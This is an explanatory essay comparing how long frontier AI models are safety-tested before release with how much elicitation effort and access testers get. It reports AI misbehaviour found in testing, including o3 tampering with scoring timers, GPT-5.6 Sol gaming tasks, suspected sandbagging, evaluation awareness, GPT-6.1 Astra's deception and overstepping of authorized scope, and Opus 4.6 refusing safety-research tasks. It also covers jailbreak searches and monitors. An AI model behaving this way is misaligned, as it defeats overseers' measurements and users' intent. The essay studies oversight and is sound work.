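# Does the length of AI safety testing matter, or do elicitation effort and depth of access matter more?

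## What is tested before release, and how long testers get

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before a company releases one, its own staff and usually some outside groups run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help a person do serious harm or could do it unprompted. Most of these tests have to fit between when a nearly finished model exists and the planned release date, which often leaves days or a few weeks. The time from a tester's first access to the deadline for results is the evaluation window, and the people who do this work disagree about how much its length matters. Some developers hold that automated tests have made short windows good enough. Many evaluators answer that even with automated tests, experts need weeks to find out what a model can do. Others care less about the length of the final window than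 about whether evaluators can work inside the company and see what its staff see.

### What the tests are for

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could lead to serious harm, and through whom. In one, a novice uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things such a novice lacks, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model family, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models, scored 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's warning threshold was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. Tests of hacking ability are more like practical exercises. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts,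 compared with 2 for its predecessor.

Testers also attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with things it should refuse. They check the model's conduct too, for instance whether it cheats on tasks or sabotages research. All of this testing happens in the same weeks, so more time on one part leaves less for the others.

The developer runs most of the tests itself. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). There are also independent evaluators such as SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, Apollo Research for deception, and METR, which measures how much models can do on their own. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. It takes no payment for them,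 though companies give it access and free use of their models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are expanding such work while doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence.

Outsiders mostly test at the developer's invitation, and developers can stop inviting them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, says Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

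Developers use the test results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI sorts models into levels, of which High and Critical call for stronger protections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity and still released it in September 2026, with stricter safeguards for customers and new controls on its own staff's use. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its jump in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic later took a middle course by releasing a single model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

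So a test that underestimates what a model can do can lead a company to protect it too weakly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Evaluators have underelicited a model when better elicitation would have produced a higher result. In both system cards, OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

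### One evaluation from first access to report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, shows roughly how this testing works. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got its first checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) on November 4 and shared preliminary findings on November 14. The public report came out on November 19.

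Much of the work was done before the testing window opened, so a count of the days in the window leaves out this preparation time. METR already had its threat models, which were AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold and AI systems that acquire resources and survive without human help. It also had an automated test suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks that software runs and scores, mostly in programming and AI research. For each task, METR had an estimate of how long a person needs, in most cases from timing contractors who had done it.

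Once access began, METR had the model attempt every task and fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long each task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then checked whether that number might be far too low. It compared its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, with OpenAI's Codex and a simple alternative. METR's own seemed to do best, and with Codex the estimated time horizon fell below an hour. METR also raised the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, to 32 million tokens, its highest yet, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Staff read many failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found some broken or ambiguous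 tasks. Dropping seven of them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. If runs in which the model had gamed the scoring counted as successes, the estimate was 3 hours 50 minutes. None of this changed METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. To cover later models, METR extrapolated the trend aggressively and got an upper figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still short of what it thought either threat would require.

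Some of the assurance rested on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. Among other things, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. In a later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, written under the same terms, METR (2026) explains that it understood this review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

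The choice of checkpoint can affect results as much as the choice of tasks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced the model. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who gets an early checkpoint may be measuring a weaker model than the public will use.

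### Days, hours, computing power and access

Arguments about "testing time" often fail to distinguish between calendar days, expert hours, computing power and depth of access. Most of the public argument is about calendar days, probably because they are the easiest for outsiders to count.

The length of a testing window does not determine how many hours experts spend testing. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, one that works across many forbidden requests. But it could not then run the tests to check OpenAI's final fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Those tests required access to the final configuration early enough to run them. Automated test suites also take expert time, because someone has to judge what the scores mean. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tasks that its time horizon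 was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

More computing power can reduce the number of days some testing takes. OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If the work divides evenly, that would take about 29 days on 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 3 days on 10,000. Human testers were still needed, though. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing of the same model, often within hours.

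UK AISI's depth of access gave it help that an ordinary attacker lacks. With black-box access, a tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. With white-box access, the tester can examine all of the model's internals. UK AISI had grey-box access for GPT-5.6. It could read the exact safety policies, see in real time how the filters labeled each request, and follow the reasoning of the model that polices the conversations. METR got GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and a "railfree" version of the model, without the usual refusals.

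A version that does not refuse is very useful to a tester. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, well under the expert baseline of 80%. Much of the shortfall came from refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper bound, the score was 90%. More days with the refusing model would not have shown where its knowledge lay between 63% and 90%.

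### The report that made the dispute public

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which cited eight people familiar with the matter. It reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had been given six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One current tester called the change "reckless", a word City AM quoted in its headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

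The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two complaints from the same report besides the length of testing. The first is that OpenAI had promised specialized tests for misuse, with custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, but had performed them only on older and less capable models. The second is that it let testers evaluate checkpoints that it then continued to develop, which a former technical employee considered bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

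Six months and a few days are not directly comparable, because the first describes a whole period of testing and the second describes what particular people got. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but its system card does not state how long any of them had access. At least one tester of o3, the model then awaiting release, had more than a few days. OpenAI's system card, published the following week, put METR's work at 15 days, and METR itself wrote of "only three weeks". The two may have counted from different starting points. Other testers could still have had less than a week, as the Financial Times' sources described.

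### The documented windows

Developers publish these figures irregularly. The fullest collection is miclchen's. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries quote system cards or evaluators' reports, but miclchen warns readers to check the originals before relying on the collection. The rows marked miclchen below therefore deserve less weight than those from OpenAI's own cards.

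| Model and release | Tester | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks", black-box | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
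| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | miclchen |
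| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; preliminary findings after 10 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
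| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red-teaming firms | More than a month, from June 3; safeguards only | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Several rounds of safeguard testing | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | "A limited amount of testing time" for monitorability | OpenAI |
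| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | Ticong |

The table does not show a steady decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. Most of the increase came around or after the Financial Times report. UK AISI had about a week to test Claude models in late 2025 and three working days in February 2026. The longest recent entry, for GPT-5.6, was for breaking safeguards, so it does not show how long anyone had to measure the model's dangerous capabilities. Few entries clearly reach the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most methods. It is hard to judge how typical these periods are, since many models had outside testing of undisclosed length.

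The length of UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is not reported, but the tests it could not finish matter more. UK AISI was testing how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning and catch misbehavior. It completed four evaluations that did not involve the model acting over many steps with tools, but could not complete the ones that did. It warned that the limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

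Even when the exact number of days is known, it is only an upper limit on how long testers worked. They may wait for a working connection, or receive a new checkpoint halfway through and have to repeat earlier tests. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later, and has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest.

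## The case that automated test suites make short windows enough

If software does most of the testing, testers may need only days for work that once took months. OpenAI made a similar argument to the Financial Times, and four days after the newspaper's report it published its reasoning in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). That post accompanied the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for deciding which models need stronger protections before release. In the post, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep pace. A six-month test of GPT-5.5 that began at its launch in April 2026, for example, would still have been running when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

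### Automated tests for every model, experts for some

OpenAI sorts its capability tests into "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". Scalable evaluations are automated test suites that measure a proxy for a dangerous capability, such as answering questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the High or Critical level. Deep dives check the automated results against other evidence, which may come from experts attacking the model, biologists running laboratory studies, or an outside group doing its own evaluation.

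Every model that the framework covers goes through the automated tests before release. Staff then write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, which recommends what to do. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group can recommend no further action, so a model can be released on automated results alone. The group can also ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence.

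OpenAI's claim is roughly that experts need to check that automated tests measure the right things, but don't have to repeat that check for every model. Laboratories similarly calibrate their instruments from time to time and trust the readings in between. Some expert work would not fit into a short window. For example, when OpenAI studied whether an attacker could fine-tune a model up to the High level in areas such as biology or hacking, it shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure.

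According to The Decoder, OpenAI also defended what it leaves out of its testing in its reply to the Financial Times. It said that no standard requires steps such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

Together, the framework and the reply make a case that depends on four claims:

- Software can run many tests in parallel, so a few days are enough for a large suite.
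- Developers test checkpoints throughout training, so the final window is only the last look.
- Most releases are small steps from a model that has already had thorough testing.
- Monitoring continues after release, when the developer can still tighten the safeguards.

If all of this is true, the length of the final window is a poor guide to how well OpenAI knows its model.

Much then depends on how often the experts check. OpenAI commits to "periodic" deep dives without setting an interval, and it promises outside capability evaluations only where it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria and found that most companies keep similar discretion over important steps. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The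 scores are for written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy promises.

There is also some doubt about who would do OpenAI's deep dives. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August.

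### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is probably the best outside evidence for OpenAI's view. METR reused the suite it had run on GPT-5, so it could focus on the fairly narrow question of whether the new model was a surprise given the trend, and it found that the model was not. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time rose from 26 minutes to about 30. The result fell between two trends METR had fitted to earlier models, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four.

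Reusing a suite makes the comparison between two models more reliable than either measurement alone. Much of the uncertainty in each time horizon comes from the choice of tasks, which moves both models' results in the same direction. For example, dropping the seven faulty tasks raised both time horizons by about 28%.

Automation also let METR cope with a late change. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on November 7 and confirmed on November 11 that it was final. The next day, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, and the main results in the published version all come from tests run after the warning. Testers who had spent a week probing the model by hand could hardly have started over at that point.

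Software did much of the checking as well. A monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27 for possible cheating. Staff read those 27 and judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the time horizon by about an hour. METR also made every doubtful choice in the model's favor, counting the cheating runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks. That gave a time horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. As a check outside the automated suite, METR set the model two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

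METR was less sure that the model had not been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It expected that such a model could easily recognize a METR test. It examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, but called its evidence weak. Part of its confidence came from OpenAI's unverified assurances, including that the results fit the trend OpenAI expected from the increase in training compute and that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. More runs of the same suite would probably not have exposed a false assurance.

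The conclusion was also narrow. METR assessed only its two threat models, leaving out misuse, biological weapons and the model's alignment. It also left out sabotage inside the developer, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper work with the company. Nor could it rule out a break in the trend. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that two weeks can be enough to confirm that a model is a small advance over earlier models, when the tester has already studied the threats and the developer cooperates.

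### A release that internal tests stopped

Outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's tests if those tests never stop a release. OpenAI's tests stopped one in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two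 evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

A reusable suite is best at comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same test, so this case fits OpenAI's argument well. The decision was also costly, since Kanchwala reports that the model was to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI reportedly handled GPT-4o differently. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a 2024 report that the company sent out launch party invitations before the safety team had run its tests.

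Still, the case is better evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result than that its tests find most problems. Any problem the tests missed would have been released with the model. The two evaluations also measured how the model behaves, and a suite that detects deception may still underestimate how much a model could help someone trying to build a weapon.

### Parallel tests and earlier checkpoints

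Running tests in parallel saves time when each test is a fixed task with a score. OpenAI has extended the idea to work that people used to do by hand. For GPT-5.6, it used GPT-Red, a model it trains to find new attacks on other models. GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works.

Other parts of an evaluation have to happen in order. METR had to wait five days for OpenAI's answers to its most critical questions, and it could not test the final checkpoint until OpenAI produced it. Staff can read flagged runs only after the runs have finished. Some findings also take time to emerge. According to a person familiar with GPT-4's testing, cited by Windows Central, dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in. Today's suites might find the same capabilities in a day because testers now know to look for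 them, but that would not help with a capability that nobody has thought to test yet.

The claim that the final testing window is only the last look at a model is strongest for the developer's own staff. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It says it is still working towards full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments used in industries such as aviation. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described containing models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring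 them closely in internal use, before any customer gets them. Staff who follow a model through these stages know far more about it than the length of the final window suggests.

Outside testers usually haven't worked with the model earlier in training, as the developer's staff have. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only three days after its first one, so it had little earlier experience with the model to draw on. Even if OpenAI is right that its own staff need only a short final window, outsiders could still have too little time to check its conclusions, and would have to rely on its account of what it found earlier in training.

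### Small steps and large jumps

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that it plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one) only if their capabilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount. This saves a lot of testing, but someone still has to measure a model to find out whether its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. METR had a similar problem. It had defined an incremental step as one no bigger than the jump from o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes to the model's architecture or to what it can act on. It later acknowledged that a forecast defined by its own outcome risks being circular, and said it would define future steps by inputs, such as calendar time or computing power.

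The step from one model to the next is not always small. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help, which left it below the Critical level in cybersecurity. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its next model, Astra, might reach that level. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

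OpenAI spotted this jump itself before release, which counts in favor of testing during development. But after a jump like this, a developer can reuse much less of its earlier work. The 2025 framework says that many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, so most releases need little new stress-testing. For the Critical level, OpenAI had no safeguards to carry over. It had not yet specified which safeguards would be adequate, and the framework called for it to halt further development until it had. Writing those standards and testing the new protections takes people and time, even if the capability tests run quickly.

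A model that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor can also behave worse. GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, though OpenAI found that it rarely did so. Showing that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one therefore doesn't show that it behaves as well.

### Tests that models outgrow

A reusable suite saves time only while it can still distinguish between models. In one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests, GPT-5.1 scored 64.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. For disallowed content, OpenAI had to build a harder set of conversations because models were doing too well on the old one. These suites measure robustness and good behavior, but suites for dangerous capabilities also become too easy. METR estimated the limit of its own suite by considering a hypothetical agent that matched the best result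 any agent had achieved on each task. That agent would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR's upper projection for April 2026 already fell between those two figures, and by the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR no longer trusted the number its suite produced.

OpenAI can partly address this by treating a model as dangerous once its scores pass the threshold, and applying the safeguards without knowing exactly how capable it is. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. This works for the High level but does not show how far a model is from Critical, which requires harder tests. Experts have to build those tests before the window opens, so some of the time that automation saves during the window is spent on preparation instead.

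Suites also miss anything that nobody has written a test for. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap across the industry, with most companies scoring near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), it uses fixed tests for known risks and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behavior.

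### Monitoring after release

OpenAI promised to keep attacking GPT-5.6 with automated tools for as long as the model is in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks. Before release, it also tries to predict what monitoring will find. In a "deployment simulation", it takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaces the last reply with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and has software label the result. From this it forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When it tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare kinds of content.

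This method tests a model on something close to real use, and it takes little effort and no extra weeks. It works best for behavior that is common enough to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, which would almost never include a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. Watching a model in use can also reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI found misaligned actions in the internal use of an unreleased model, then built a monitor that caught considerably more of them in a replay.

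But the framework's own criteria limit how much monitoring after release can make up for a short window. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be felt at once or could not be remedied. Correcting a model after a biological attack would not undo the harm, so monitoring has to catch the attacker beforehand. OpenAI argues that it can, because severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. But those barriers need to be strong enough for the model's capabilities, which the tests before release were supposed to measure. OpenAI also expects people to get more out of a model after release, as their tools and techniques improve.

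## The case that testing needs calendar time

Evaluators argue for longer testing windows because following up on the scores takes time, however fast the software runs. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it never understood how to use the tools it was given, and someone has to look at what the model did to tell which. If the tools are at fault, the testers have to fix them and run the tasks again, and the second run may reveal a fault that the first one had hidden. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a larger staff cannot do them all at once.

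### From a first score to a usable one

METR (2024) set out these steps in a set of guidelines for elicitation. Testers begin by giving the model a good scaffold and some fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. They then run it on practice tasks, and keep the real test tasks aside so that they don't tailor their repairs to the test. Afterwards they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three groups:

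- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

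The testers fix what they can, rerun the practice tasks and read the new failures. They repeat this until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the top five if new types keep appearing. They then run the real test and read every run that fell short of the best possible score. If they find a spurious failure, they can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.

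Some results need further investigation. METR lists as one warning sign a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task. The task may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or the model may have made two lucky guesses. Finding out which can mean building a new test or asking a specialist whether the high-scoring answers make sense.

In METR's work on GPT-4o, fixing one fault exposed another. METR ran the model on 77 tasks, and trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. Of these mistakes, 51% seemed spurious and 45% seemed to be real limitations. METR then took 10 failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound each run to that point, had the model try again until it avoided the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the runs then succeeded, but three of the other six failed because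 the model began repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens. METR could hardly have fixed this second problem before removing the first.

This was a small experiment, and deciding which failures are spurious takes judgment. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. It also estimated only roughly how long they would take, hoping in its *autonomy evals guide* that a small team could manage this level of elicitation within a month, once it is set up and has experience with such evaluations. Most of the testing windows that developers have disclosed for outside evaluators are shorter than that.

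### Six days with o1-preview

METR's evaluation of o1-preview ended in the middle of this process. OpenAI released the model in September 2024 as an early version of o1, which it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI (2024), METR received a preliminary version on August 26 and o1-preview itself on September 3, and its testing ended on September 9.

In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use its tools and respond to feedback from them. But it seemed better than the public models at making sensible plans and writing code in one step, which suggested that the scaffold was limiting its performance. METR adapted the scaffold, for instance by having o1-preview advise other models and by generating several options at each step and selecting one. With the adapted scaffolds, o1-preview performed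 about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks at the time.

A few days of work had brought the model from behind the public models to level with the best of them. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations, and METR expected that more computing power per answer, or a little fine-tuning, would improve the results again. METR therefore could not confidently set the upper bound on the model's capabilities that a developer needs when choosing safeguards.

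Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, lists METR's time horizons for these models, which allow a rough check of this result in hindsight. They are about 20 minutes for o1-preview, 11 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 minutes for GPT-4o. After six days, o1-preview had looked no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its time horizon is nearly twice as long. METR used different tasks to measure time horizons, so the short window may explain only part of the gap. The underestimate did no identifiable harm, since a model that succeeds half the time at 20-minute tasks is far from posing the threats METR worries about. The same error would be much more serious for a model just below a danger threshold.

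### o3 and o4-mini

METR had two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025; accounts differ. It wrote, in a passage TechCrunch quoted, that it had done the evaluation in a "relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and it expected higher scores with more elicitation. Its scores were already higher than it had projected from earlier models, with time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini.

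METR also found a problem that a better scaffold would not fix. In its system card for the two models, OpenAI reports that METR caught o3 trying to game the scoring in roughly 1% of its attempts. One task was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. The scoring software would have recorded those runs as excellent, so METR had to find them before it could count them as zero.

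Seven weeks after its report on o3, METR was still working out how to reliably find runs in which a model games the score, usually called reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two methods, flagging suspiciously high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two cases, the language model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of cheating.

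Better software could shorten some of this work. METR had spent little effort on its monitor and thought a much more accurate one might well be feasible. By the time of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor was doing most of the reading. But people still had to judge the runs it flagged, and what counts as cheating can be surprisingly unclear. In one programming task, the model often wrongly assumed that the testers had given it the answers.

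METR wanted other kinds of evidence about o3 as well as more testing time. It saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs, but it thought that sandbagging might not show up there, and that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. It also said that capability testing before release is not enough to manage the risks by itself. Although METR was unsure how much more o3 could do, it was confident enough to say that its results did not indicate significant catastrophic risk.

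### Why Apollo did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its launch and decided that it could not reach a conclusion. According to a summary that Apollo helped to write in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this preliminary testing found no egregious misbehavior, but the model often said that it thought it was in a test. The ability to tell a test from real use, called evaluation awareness, makes good behavior in a test much less reassuring, since the model may be behaving well only because it knows that testers are watching.

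Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model has the goals its developers intended. It expected those experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the summary, Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

This is probably the clearest case for the evaluators' argument, because Apollo learned which experiments it needed only by running the ones it already had. But some of the work could perhaps have started sooner, since earlier Claude models had also remarked on being in tests. It is also unclear how many weeks would have been enough. Anthropic's own staff addressed evaluation awareness by suppressing the model's internal representations of it, which a tester with black-box access cannot do.

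UK AISI did produce findings about the same model in three working days. It had a set of tasks for testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research, and it compared three Claude models on them. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, which refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, up from 72%.

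Three days was therefore enough for useful comparisons, but UK AISI listed several gaps in its testing. It had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not looked at any other route to harm. It could not rule out that the model sabotages research extremely rarely, or only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. The model also made few remarks about testing in UK AISI's tests but many in Apollo's. The two groups ran different tests, and when time is short, testers tend to drop follow-up work such as finding out why the model reacted so differently.

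Anthropic's own staff, also working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software, analyze results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

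Some checking also continued after the launch. Over the next month, a better method for detecting cheating found 17 more suspect answers in three results on general-capability benchmarks. Anthropic corrected the scores, but the changes were too small to matter, at most a quarter of a percentage point each.

### Studies with people

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing:

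| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
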